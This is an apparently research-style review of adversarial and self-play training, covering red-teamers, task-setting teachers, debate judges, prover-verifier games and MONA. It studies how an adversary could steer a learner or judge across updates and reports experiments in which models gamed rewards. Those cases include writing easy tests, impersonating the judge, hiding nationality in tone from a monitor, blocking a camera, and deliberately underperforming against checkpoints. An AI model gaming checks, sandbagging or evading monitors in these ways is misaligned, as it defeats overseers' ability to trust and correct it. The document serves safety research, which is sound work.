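The first part trains the attack and the second trains the defence, but both change the same weights. Training the attack therefore changes the defence as a side effect, which alters the attacker's later reward by about α∇φR · ∇θR. This number is positive if learning to attack makes the model easier to attack, and negative if knowing the attacks helps the model resist them. So the attacker has influence even if the defender never trains on its prompts. But neither gradient includes the side effect, because each treats the other role as fixed. (Training the defence has an equal and opposite side effect, so for small steps the two cancel.)

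When one model plays both attacker and defender, developers have to apply each role's reward only to the text written in that role. If a successful attack earns the attacker 1 and the defender −1, the combined reward is always zero, and the model can't learn from it. With separate rewards, if the model deliberately gives a harmful answer as the defender so that its attack succeeds, the attack earns 1 but the answer earns −1, so training makes such answers rarer.

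In the two-attack example, the attacker gains 0.16 from the feint over two episodes, and the defender loses the same amount. A model that weighted both roles' rewards equally would gain nothing from the feint, however long the reward window. But training on the combined reward doesn't work. If developers lengthened the window and still credited attacks with only the attacker's rewards, training would again reward the feint, even though the same weights would also take the defender's loss.

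The rewards also stop cancelling if the model plays against its own saved checkpoints, because the old copy's rewards no longer count. Suppose that each version's average margin over an older one equals the difference in their skill, and that version 2 reaches the same skill either way.

| | Skill of versions 0, 1 and 2 | Version 1's margin over version 0 | Version 2's margin over version 1 | Total |
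|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 plays at full strength | 0, 4, 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Version 1 holds back | 0, 2, 8 | 2 | 6 | 8 |

If version 1 holds back, it loses two points and version 2 gains them. Scoring each episode separately discourages this, while adding the two versions' scores gives the same total either way. But if developers compare several training runs and keep the one whose latest version beats its predecessor by the most, they favour holding back. They would also favour runs that learned late. Drawing opponents from many old checkpoints reduces the advantage, and testing every run against the same outside opponents removes it.

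### A model that sets its own tasks

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also uses one set of weights for two roles, a proposer and a solver. The proposer writes small programming tasks, such as predicting a program's output or finding an input that produces a given output. Software runs the programs to check the tasks and the answers. If the solver succeeds on a fraction s of its attempts at a task, the proposer's reward is 1 − s, or 0 if every attempt fails.

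This reward depends only on how often the solver currently succeeds, although the paper describes it as capturing how much the model should improve by training on the task. Two tasks that the solver gets right a quarter of the time earn the same reward, even if training on only one of them would help.

This game isn't zero-sum, so the combined reward can vary. The paper's overall objective adds λ times the solver's success to the proposer's reward, which for s between 0 and 1 gives

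(1 − s) + λs = 1 − (1 − λ)s.

With λ = 0.5, a task that the solver gets right 90 percent of the time gives a total reward of 0.55, and one that it gets right 10 percent of the time gives 0.95. A model trained on that total could increase its reward by failing on purpose, as long as it sometimes succeeded. The actual training rule avoids this by giving each response only the reward for its own role. The solver gets 1 for a correct answer and −0.5 for a wrong but properly formatted one, regardless of the proposer's reward.

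The system used no outside training data and practised only on code, yet its average maths score rose by 10.9 points when it started from a general 7-billion-parameter model and by 15.2 when it started from a coding model of the same size. Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points overall. A task-setter can evidently produce useful practice without being rewarded for its effect on later learning.

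### Tasks just out of reach

The idea of rewarding a task-setter for a learner's difficulty is older than language-model self-play. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017), two agents called Alice and Bob have separate weights and take turns in the same environment. Alice acts for t_A steps and stops. Bob then has to undo what Alice did or, if the environment resets, repeat it, which takes t_B steps. Their rewards are

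Bob: −γt_B

Alice: γ · max(0, t_B − t_A),

where γ is only a scaling factor. If Bob fails, t_B counts as whatever remained of the episode after Alice's turn. In a 30-step episode, a three-step task that Bob can't do earns Alice 24γ, while a ten-step one earns 10γ. Alice therefore does best with the simplest task that Bob fails. Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that in small, predictable environments, Bob takes the fastest route for every task at equilibrium, which leaves Alice with no reward at all.

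PAIRED, from Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, uses a second learner to judge whether a task is possible. An adversary builds a maze, and two agents called the protagonist and the antagonist both try to solve it. The adversary and the antagonist earn the regret, which here means

U(antagonist) − U(protagonist),

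where U is an agent's return in that maze. An impossible maze earns nothing because both agents fail. If faster solutions earn more, the adversary does best with the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't.

After training, PAIRED's protagonists solved an unfamiliar labyrinth in 40 percent of trials and a harder maze in 18 percent. Agents trained against a plain minimax adversary, which earns reward whenever the agent does badly, solved them in 10 percent and 0 percent. Dennis and colleagues also tried a minimax adversary that could push on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. They raised its strength over 300 iterations, after which it could make the task impossible, and the robot's reward stayed at zero for the rest of training. The adversary made the task impossible because that was the surest way to make the robot fail in the current episode, and this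 kept the robot weak in later episodes even though the adversary earned no reward for that.

The paper observes that a minimax adversary has no incentive to guide the agent's learning. Strictly speaking, PAIRED's adversary doesn't have one either. Its mazes get harder because the protagonist learns to solve the easy ones, so the adversary has to find new ones that the protagonist fails.

R-Zero, introduced by Huang and colleagues in 2025, applies a similar idea to language models called the challenger and the solver. According to *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026), each stays frozen while the other trains. The solver answers every question several times, and p is the share of its answers that match the most common one. The challenger earns

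1 − 2|p − 1/2|,

minus a penalty for repetitive questions. If four of eight answers agree, it earns 1. If six agree it earns 0.5, and if all eight agree it earns nothing, even if they are all wrong. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which trains models to use tools, objects that this reward measures how confused the solver is, not whether solving the problem would improve it.

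R-Zero also uses one batch of questions to update the challenger and a fresh batch to train the solver, a procedure that *Learning What to Practice* (2026) follows. No question is used for both, so the challenger influences the solver only through its general habits, but those habits could still matter. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), which is built on R-Zero's code, runs five challenger updates and then ten solver updates, because a single solver update changes the solver's ability very little. If the challenger's reward covered several of these cycles, the solver would learn enough in that time for the challenger to exploit.

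### A teacher paid for measured improvement

In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) scored the student after it had trained. Their system, SOAR, starts with two copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and trains them separately as teacher and student. The goal is to improve the student on competition maths problems that the original model failed in all 128 attempts. The teacher never sees those problems. Each round has four steps.

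1. The teacher receives the same general prompt as always and writes four sets of 64 questions, with answers.
2. For each set, four copies of the student train on it for ten updates.
3. The software tests the copies on 64 of the hard problems. A set earns the copies' average accuracy after training minus the student's accuracy before it.
4. The teacher's update makes the better-scoring sets more likely, and the student goes back to its starting weights.

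The return in step 4 has one exception. When the teacher's recent average reward passes 0.01, the software makes a trained copy the student's new starting point. That threshold is less than one extra problem solved out of 64.

Writing m for accuracy on the hard problems, the teacher's reward is m(θ′) − m(θ), where θ′ is the student after ten updates. The questions can't change m(θ), so the teacher's gradient is just

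(∂θ′/∂φ)ᵀ · ∂m(θ′)/∂θ′.

The teacher's reward has the shaping term but no direct term, so the teacher earns reward only by changing what the student learns. This happens within a single episode for the teacher. Sundaram and colleagues don't differentiate through the student's training. As with M-FOS, trial and error is enough. Subtracting the earlier accuracy doesn't affect the teacher's update, because the training algorithm compares sets within a round, which all start from the same student. The subtraction matters only for deciding when to promote. *Reinforcement Teaching* (2022) had already rewarded a teacher for the same before-and-after difference.

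The researchers compared teachers by training new students on the hard problems and 128 questions from each kind of teacher. The table shows the percentage of unseen hard problems that students solved at least once in 32 attempts.

| Extra questions | MATH | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 8.2 |
| From a teacher rewarded for the student's current difficulty | 14.1 | 9.6 |
| From a SOAR teacher | 19.1 | 11.2 |

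The results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation on MATH of 7.5 points for the current-difficulty teachers and 3.7 for SOAR's. One of the three current-difficulty teachers wrote questions from which students learned little or nothing. SOAR's questions had correct answers less often (36.5 percent against 55.5 percent) but covered a much wider range of ideas. A reward for the student's progress can therefore favour questions that a check for correct answers would reject.

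The comparison may also be a little unfair to the current-difficulty reward. Sundaram and colleagues describe it on their project page as favouring questions that the student gets right about half the time, but the formula in their paper, which is Absolute Zero's, favours much harder questions. With their 32 attempts per question, the expected reward is (1 − s) − (1 − s)³², where s is the student's success rate, and it peaks when the student succeeds about 11 percent of the time. A reward that peaked at one half might have produced a better teacher.

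SOAR met the influence, span and speed conditions by design, but the teacher could observe almost nothing. It got the same prompt every round and had no record of the student's answers. It could still learn to steer the student because the student kept starting from the same weights, so a set that helped once would probably help again. Restoring the student between the teacher's episodes made steering easier here, since each episode contained the updates the teacher needed to influence.

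This procedure does not require the student to benefit. A developer could use the same trial and error to search for attacks that leave a defender weaker, by rewarding a red-teamer for how often the defender fails after training on its attacks. ShapeLLM could steer its opponent only through single-token moves, whereas SOAR's teacher used free text. SOAR needed a lot of compute, though. Each group of four question sets takes 16 student training runs, and a full run used 32 high-end GPUs for two days or more.

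### Kept weak or kept improvable

Only SOAR's rule scores the learner after an update. The last column shows what each task-setter's reward would favor in later rounds if it covered them too.

| System | Task-setter's reward | Learner that it scores | Learner it would prefer later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric self-play | Bob's extra time over Alice's | Bob as it is | One that stays slow |
| PAIRED | Antagonist's return minus protagonist's | Both agents as they are | A protagonist that stays behind |
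| Absolute Zero | 1 − s, or 0 at the extremes | The solver as it is | One that rarely succeeds |
| R-Zero | Highest when half the answers agree | The solver as it is | One that stays undecided |
| SOAR | Accuracy after training minus accuracy before | The student after ten updates | One that still has easy gains to make |

In the first four systems, the task-setter is rewarded for difficulty that training is meant to remove. If its reward covered many updates, it would gain by setting tasks that the learner fails and learns little from. This would be harder in PAIRED, where the protagonist and the antagonist practise in the same mazes, because the adversary would need mazes from which only the antagonist learned.

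A reward for improvement is safer over a long period if the student keeps its progress and setbacks count against the teacher. The changes then add up to the student's final score minus its first one. If a teacher lets a student's score fall from 50 to 40 percent and then brings it back to 50, the teacher loses 0.10 and regains 0.10, for a total of zero. If later rewards count for less, the total is negative. *Reinforcement Teaching* keeps the negative reward to deter actions that make the student worse. If a developer rewarded only gains, the teacher could earn 0.10 every time it made the student forget and relearn the same thing.

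SOAR is different because the student usually loses its progress after each round, so a teacher can earn the same gain again with similar questions until a promotion raises the student's starting point. In a run on HARP, the teacher's reward climbed until a promotion at around round 27, then fell, and didn't climb steadily again until round 80. A teacher rewarded for its total over all 200 rounds might do better by avoiding promotion. A steady gain of 0.009 per round, just under the promotion threshold, would add up to 1.8 without the student ever being promoted. SOAR's teachers had no such incentive, because each set of questions was compared only with others from the same round.

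*The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) trains tutoring models on a student's learning gain, and found that whether such a reward favours teaching over simply giving the answer depends on how the developer measures learning. If the test lets the student reuse an answer the tutor has just given it, the tutor can earn full reward and leave the student no better at solving the next problem. The student in this work is a frozen language model, so any learning has to happen within the conversation. *Sherpa* (2026) also rewards a teacher for a student's improvement over a tutoring dialogue.

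## Debate and prover-verifier training

In debate, a model earns reward by persuading a judge. A debater can therefore have two targets, its opponent and the judge, and it has different incentives to steer each.

### How a debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise models more capable than themselves. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and each model is trained to maximise its chance of winning.

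In an example from Irving and colleagues, two debaters argue about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to think of the passport problem, because each debater gains by pointing out what the other missed. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, the researchers hope that both debaters will tell the truth at equilibrium.

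People don't have time to judge every debate in a long training run, so Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. The judge then has its own weights, which developers could update as they collect more verdicts.

### Steering the opponent and steering the judge

Let P be the probability that Alice wins. It depends on Alice's parameters φ, Bob's parameters θ and the judge's parameters ψ, and Bob's reward is 1 − P. Suppose that Bob and the judge both update after a debate and that Alice's objective also covers the next debate. The shaping term in Alice's gradient then has two parts:

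(∂θ′/∂φ)ᵀ · ∂P/∂θ′ + (∂ψ′/∂φ)ᵀ · ∂P/∂ψ′.

The first part rewards Alice for changing what Bob learns. As in other zero-sum games, it disappears once Bob has found a best response, because ∂P/∂θ′ is then zero. The second part rewards Alice for changing what the judge learns, and it can remain even when the judge is fully trained. The judge is trained to match its labels, not to lower Alice's chance of winning, so its training doesn't drive ∂P/∂ψ′ to zero. Freezing the judge removes the second part, because ψ′ no longer depends on φ.

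Irving and colleagues argued that letting debaters use information from past debates would not change optimal play, because in a repeated zero-sum game a debater can do at least as well by treating each game as separate. This assumes that the game stays the same. If the judge learns from the debates, each debate changes how the judge decides the next one, and losing an early debate could be worthwhile.

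Any change in the judge that helps Alice hurts Bob by the same amount. If retraining led the judge to side with Bob in 60 percent of debates instead of 50, Bob's average reward per debate would rise by 0.10 and Alice's would fall by 0.10. The debaters would therefore push the judge in opposite directions, but their efforts would cancel only if they had equal influence on its training. They could also distort the judge together without either gaining. If long speeches win debates, both debaters will write them, and a judge retrained on the results may favour length even more, while each debater still wins half the time.

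Both debaters can gain from the same distortion only if the reward isn't zero-sum. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both were honest, but noted that without an independent definition of honesty, the debaters could collude on consistent-sounding lies.

They also suggested letting each debater see the other's internal activations from earlier turns. Training would treat those activations as constants, so Alice could not learn through backpropagation to produce activations that changed Bob's actions. AdvGame's stop-gradient does something similar. But Alice could still learn by trial and error which statements lead Bob into mistakes later in the debate.

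### What a misleading argument teaches the judge

How a misleading argument affects a retrained judge depends on where the labels come from. Suppose Alice wins a debate with a false argument. If the judge trains on human verdicts, the label records a win for Alice, so the judge learns to accept the argument. The trick then works better next time, and Alice gives up nothing to gain that advantage.

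If the judge trains on independently checked answers, it learns to reject the argument instead. A short-sighted Alice would use the trick in every debate until it stopped working. An Alice rewarded over several judge updates might do better by using it rarely, so that the judge had few examples to learn from.

A judge's verdicts can be poor training labels even when a critic takes part. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) paired strong debaters with weaker judges on programming and logic problems, without training any of them. In three of the five pairings, adding a critic reduced how often the judge accepted wrong answers by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. In the other two, the critic made no significant difference, and the judge checked claims much less often after the critic's turn. A judge retrained on its verdicts from those two pairings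 would learn from mistakes the critic had not corrected.

### Debate training with a frozen judge

In their first experiment, Irving and colleagues used a fixed judge, a small network they had already trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels. Two debaters then argued for different digits by revealing pixels, which they chose by searching through possible moves. With six pixels, the judge was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9 percent when the debaters chose them. The researchers thought training the judge alongside the debaters would make a particularly bad test, because it would require the correct answers, which debate is supposed to do without.

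Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained the debaters but not the judge. The debaters were copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and argued about short stories that the judge could read only through the debaters' quotations. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo already fine-tuned on human verdicts from earlier debates. The reward for each speech was the judge's expected confidence in the speaker's side at the end of the debate.

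Training had two iterations, each of which added 7,512 pairs of speeches to the data and restarted from the same initial debater. The judge never trained on these debaters' speeches, but it was 4 percentage points more accurate when judging the fully trained debaters than the initial ones. Training models to persuade the judge without an opponent brought no such improvement.

Arnesen and colleagues also tested whether the models' success carried over to a different judge, an untrained GPT-4o. The debaters' win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the models trained without an opponent. Those models seem to have learned the weaknesses of one particular judge, which was a fixed target because its weights never changed.

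In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained one Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to play two roles, updating it in both at every step. Alice solves a maths problem and Bob criticises the solution. A weaker, frozen judge votes eight times, and each role earns its share of the votes, so six votes for Alice give Alice 0.75 and Bob 0.25. Separate penalties apply for bad formatting and overlong critiques. Alice's accuracy on unseen problems peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without Bob and 77.3 percent when the reward came from checking the answers.

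Without Bob, Alice learned to exploit the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. By 60 percent of the way through training, almost every solution contained such comments. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial even though its weights had not changed, apparently because Alice had found text that drew short, lenient evaluations.

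With Bob, the judge stayed accurate much longer, but Bob could also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tests panels of several judges instead of one. But a panel might add little protection against steering if developers retrained every judge on the same debates, because the judges could all learn the same mistake.

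Kenton and colleagues also played saved versions of Alice and Bob against slightly earlier and later opponents. Alice seemed to stop improving after about 40 percent of the run and Bob after about 25 percent, and there were no clear cycles. Irving and colleagues had worried that both debaters might become honest, forget how to expose lies and then lose to a debater that went back to lying. Such a cycle could resemble shaping even if neither debater had an incentive to steer the other.

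### A verifier that learns from its provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) retrained the judge in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. Their prover writes solutions to grade-school maths problems, and the judge, a smaller model called the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. They prompt the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky one for incorrect solutions that convince it.

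Each round begins by training a new verifier on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from the initial prover and the provers of earlier rounds. The prover then trains against that verifier, which stays fixed. Both models start every round from the same initial weights, so only the collection of solutions carries over. A sneaky prover can still influence later verifiers through that collection, but its reward comes entirely from the current verifier, so the span condition fails. The researchers know the correct answers, so the prover can't corrupt the labels and affects only which mistakes later verifiers learn to recognise.

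The verifiers became harder to fool over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues tested them against three kinds of newly trained sneaky prover. A verifier with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute resisted all three for 8,000 steps in every round after the first. Two of the three could still exploit a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute until round 4. The sneaky solutions also became subtler. In a pilot study with some design flaws, people who had 45 seconds per solution judged the later ones less accurately. If a developer used hurried human verdicts as labels, a sneaky prover might corrupt those labels too.

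One version of the reward produced a pattern that looks like shaping. The prover received the verifier's score if its solution suited its role, and a fixed penalty otherwise. From round 1 to round 3, the sneaky prover needed fewer steps to fool the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that helpful and sneaky solutions had developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to check the maths. If so, a later sneaky prover could succeed by copying the helpful style. A prover rewarded across rounds might learn to set this up, but these provers weren't rewarded for doing so.

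If this reward covered several rounds, both roles would also share an interest in a verifier that scored everything highly, because both would earn more. The version that worked best subtracts the average score for each problem, so a generally lenient verifier would not raise either role's reward.

The researchers chose the mix of old and new solutions partly by whether the verifier became more robust from round to round. This also added a little outer selection, favouring training recipes whose provers teach the verifier well.

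| Experiment | Judge | Training of debaters or provers | What earns reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues | Trained in advance, then frozen | None | Winning one debate |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Fine-tuned in advance, then frozen | Two iterations of self-play | The judge's confidence at the end of one debate |
| Kenton and colleagues | Frozen | Both roles at every step | A share of eight votes on one debate, minus penalties |
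| Kirchner and colleagues | New verifier each round | Many steps per round against a fixed verifier | The current verifier's score, if correctness suits the role |

### Market making and per-step myopia

Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) replaces the second debater with a model that predicts what a person will eventually conclude about a question. At each step, an adversary presents an argument and the predictor revises its estimate. The adversary receives more reward the further the estimate moves. The steps repeat until the estimate settles. After training, the developers keep the predictor and discard the adversary.

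Hubinger warns that an adversary rewarded for how much it moves the predictor's estimate, totalled over all the steps, might release information in tiny pieces. It could also mislead the predictor first. Suppose the estimate starts at 50 percent, the full evidence would raise it to 90, and a misleading argument would lower it to 20 but stop working once the evidence was out. If the adversary starts with the evidence, the estimate moves 40 points and the adversary can't move it any further. If it starts with the misleading argument, the estimate falls 30 points and then rises 70 when the evidence comes out, for a total of 100. A predictor that had learned to expect the correction would barely react to the misleading argument, so this strategy would mainly work early in training.

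To prevent such strategies, Hubinger's proposal requires per-step myopia, meaning the model chooses each argument only for its effect on the current step. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives the example of a myopic agent trained to imitate a person, which would never imitate the person badly now to make them easier to imitate later.

Per-step myopia doesn't suit debate, because a good opening statement has to survive the rebuttals that follow. Debate can instead use per-episode myopia, in which a debater plans for the whole current debate but nothing beyond it. Hubinger argues that debate "basically requires" this, because a debater that tried to maximise its reward across all debates might deceive people in some of them to gain more reward in others.

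He expects per-step myopia to be easier to check than per-episode myopia, because a developer would only have to detect whether a model plans several steps ahead at all, not whether its plans stop at the end of the episode.

However, market making may handle fewer questions than debate. A commenter on the proposal gave the example of adding N numbers when each argument can mention only two numbers and their sum. Market making needs a transcript whose length grows with N, while a debate transcript grows only with log N because the debaters can keep narrowing their disagreement to a smaller part of the sum.

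### What the theory of debate leaves out

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses arguments that sound persuasive but are too complicated for a judge to evaluate. It treats debate as a zero-sum game with a fixed procedure for deciding the winner. A protocol succeeds if, at every equilibrium, the answering model is right about almost all questions of the kind it trains on. This standard applies only to the strategies that training should end with, so debaters could still mislead each other during training. It also doesn't cover a judge that changes in response to the debates.

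*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, outlines an argument that a system trained with debate would not set out to cause serious harm. It focuses on low-stakes settings, where a few bad actions can't do serious harm by themselves and average behaviour is what matters. According to Elasky and colleagues, the argument depends on a trusted reward signal and on assumptions about convergence, exploration and obfuscated arguments. A debater that could steer its judge would undermine the trusted reward signal. Low stakes would also offer less protection, because one misleading debate could cause errors in many later ones.

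None of the four experiments in the table rewarded a debater or prover for anything that happened after an update to the judge, and none retrained the judge on verdicts from the debates it was supervising. They therefore do not show whether debaters would learn to steer how a judge learns, or whether two opposing debaters would cancel each other's influence.

Kenton and colleagues' maths problems would suit a test, because researchers can check the answers. They could train two groups of debaters, each with its own judge, and retrain each judge at regular intervals on its own verdicts. One group would be rewarded for each debate separately, and the other for its total across several retrainings. The researchers would then test both judges on debates between unrelated models. If the second group's judge were less accurate, that would suggest the debaters had learned to distort it because their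 reward spanned several retrainings. Repeating the test with judges retrained on the checked answers would show how much of the effect depended on using verdicts as labels.

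## What episode resets and short-sighted objectives remove

Developers who use debate or red-teaming usually reward the adversary for one debate or attack at a time, and many training setups also reset some state between episodes. Both choices limit the adversary's incentive to steer how its target learns, but they affect different conditions that the incentive depends on.

| Measure | Effect on the five conditions | What can still carry over |
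|---|---|---|
| Reset the environment | Removes influence through the environment's state | The target's weights |
| Clear the adversary's memory | Weakens observability | Habits stored in the adversary's weights |
| Restore the target's weights | Removes influence on later episodes | Stored training data |
| Set the discount to zero | Removes span, even within an episode | Benefits of the adversary's earlier behaviour |
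| Reward one episode at a time | Removes span across target updates | Shaping within the episode |
| Block gradients through the target's update | Removes one way of computing the shaping term | Later rewards credited by trial and error |

The three short-sighted objectives do nothing about outer selection.

### Three kinds of reset

In Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, only the agent's previous move carried over from one step to the next, so resetting the environment after each step would have removed the incentive. In adversarial training, the target's weights carry over too. A developer can start each attack with a fresh inbox and an empty conversation, but the target will still have learned from the previous attack, so ∂θ₁/∂φ is unchanged.

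Clearing the adversary's memory stops it from adjusting its behaviour to what the target has learned so far, but the adversary can still follow a fixed strategy that works on a learning target. Khan and colleagues tested the Good Shepherd, a shaping agent with no memory between episodes, in their larger grid games. In the grid prisoner's dilemma, it scored 16.2 per episode and its opponent 24.4, well above the scores of two naive learners. In the grid version of matching pennies, it scored 0.00, compared with 0.14 for Shaper. A fixed strategy can shape an opponent in one game and fail in another. The Good Shepherd was trained on reward summed over whole trials, so clearing its memory between episodes did not shorten the period its objective covered.

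Restoring the target's weights after every episode removes the benefit of shaping, but it also discards what the target learned, which was the purpose of the training. The timing of the reset also matters. SOAR restored its student only after rewarding the teacher for the student's improvement, so the teacher still benefited from shaping the student. Stored data can also carry influence past a reset, as it did in Kirchner and colleagues' verifier training.

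A developer could compromise by training the defender on one attacker's output and then replacing that attacker with a new one. The defender keeps what it learned, but the old attacker never faces the updated defender. This takes extra compute and gives up some of the benefit of letting both models adapt to each other, which was considerable in OpenAI's controlled runs. The protection would be weaker if the new attacker started from the old one's weights, because it would inherit any habit that left defenders vulnerable and could then exploit that vulnerability.

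### What counts as credit

Let G₁ be the adversary's reward in the episode before a target update and G₂ its reward in the episode after. A standard policy-gradient method changes the probability of an action a, taken in situation x during the first episode, in proportion to

∇φ log π(a | x) · C,

where π is the adversary's policy and C is the credit for the action. With a discount of zero, C is only the immediate reward. With a per-episode return, it can be as much as G₁. With a cross-episode objective, it also includes G₂, so training reinforces first-episode actions that made the target easier to beat.

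The target's update doesn't appear in this formula, so blocking gradients through it changes nothing. Blocking matters only for methods such as LOLA and unrolled GANs, which differentiate through the target's learning. AdvGame's main protection is that its objective contains no rewards from later episodes, rather than its stop-gradient. If a developer also credited the adversary with G₂, trial and error could find the same strategies with the stop-gradient still in place, as it did for M-FOS.

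A zero discount is stricter than a per-episode return because it also removes the reward for setting up a later message in the same conversation, which makes some useful attacks harder to learn. Krueger and colleagues showed with Q-learners that a zero discount is not a complete guarantee.

### Memory that crosses the boundary

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) deliberately trained agents to use one episode to do better in the next. In one experiment, an agent searched a small maze for a target over two episodes. Its position reset between them, but the maze and the target's location stayed the same. The agent was a recurrent network that kept its internal state between the episodes and lost it only when a new maze began. Its objective was the total reward from both episodes, with a small penalty for every step.

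Successful searches averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. In tests with more episodes than the agent had trained on, searches in the third to fifth took between 42 and 44 steps, so it kept most of the gain. The network also received a signal whenever an episode ended, but such a signal doesn't stop reward or information from crossing the boundary between episodes.

With a learning defender in place of the maze, this design would meet the span condition and much of the observability condition. Memory lets the agent use what it found earlier, and the summed reward makes exploration worthwhile.

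*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the general form of RL², in which the network's weights update once every K episodes and the objective covers all K. The update schedule alone is not a sign of a leak, because ordinary training also collects many episodes before each update. However, ordinary training credits each action only with rewards from the same episode.

Clearing a network's internal state does not clear saved notes, shared files or a library of successful attacks. If software puts any of these into the attacker's next prompt, the attacker has a memory again. OpenAI's test of GPT-Red on ten consecutive tasks showed that a red-teamer can use such a record.

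Separate copies of an environment can influence each other too. Krueger and colleagues state that context swapping, their method of rotating learners among copies, relies on the copies not doing so. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found that OpenAI agents in supposedly isolated environments had exchanged messages on a shared, unsanctioned board (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

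### Value estimates at a time limit

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms estimate how much reward is still to come and add that estimate to an action's credit. At a true ending, such as the end of a chess game, the estimate should be zero. A time limit is different if the task could have continued. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) recommends using the credit

r + γV(s′),

where r is the last reward, s′ is the state in which time ran out and V is the estimated value of continuing. The adversary then gets credit for reward that it never collected.

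This correction usually helps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant improvements on simulated walking tasks and notes that researchers often overlook the setting or leave it undocumented. The method doesn't normally treat the start of the next episode as a continuation of the last one. But a developer might cut one long interaction into several short "episodes" and update the target between them. The estimate V(s′) could then include the reward the adversary expects from the updated target.

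A programming error can link episodes in a similar way. If the software fails to register that an episode has ended, it may credit the attacker with the estimated value of the next episode's opening state. If every episode starts with the same empty prompt, that estimate is always the same, so the extra credit doesn't favour one action over another. But if the prompt contains notes on the defender's recent behaviour, the estimate can be higher after a successful feint. In the two-attack example, it could be 0.90 after the attacker opens with B and 0.54 after it opens with A, the same difference that made the feint worthwhile under an explicit two-episode objective.

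### MONA: short-sighted training within an episode

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested short-sighted training on models that could set up undeserved rewards several steps in advance. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Each action earns

r = rᴵ + rᴬ,

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's judgement of how much the action will help later. Nothing that happens after the action changes its credit. The agent can still learn useful long plans, but only if the overseer can see in advance that each step is sensible.

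The experiments concern steps within an episode, and the main ones don't involve a second learning model. They are relevant to span because ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards but differed in whether rewards from later steps counted towards earlier ones.

In one task, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It was rewarded for correct tests and for code that passed them, but not for covering the problem well. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, so its measured reward was high but its code did badly on separate, better tests. The MONA model earned less measured reward but wrote better code. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times and found that models tried writing easy tests under both methods, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

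Another task asked the model to remove an applicant's nationality from a loan application and then make a decision from the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, this model's performance fell sharply, but the MONA model's did not.

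The third task was a small grid game in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used the original researchers' released data to calculate final results for a neural-network version.

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Intended behaviour |
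|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Farquhar and colleagues also prove that, when choosing an action, a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its current state, reward and approval, but not later states or rewards. The proof traces the causal paths from an action to what the agent is rewarded for, and in MONA none of these paths passes through a later step. They point out that this result concerns incentives and does not guarantee behaviour. An agent may stumble on the first half of a long strategy because that half earns high reward by itself, then learn the second half when it gets there. The red-teamer that first earns reward for harmless requests in an unusual style could do the same.

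### When approval brings the long horizon back

The approval reward can undo the protection. In a variation on the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model make a decision from each summary and used that decision as the approval for the summary. The summariser soon learned to signal nationality through tone again. Freezing the decision model had stopped the two models from learning a code together, but the summariser could still learn which wording changed the frozen model's decisions.

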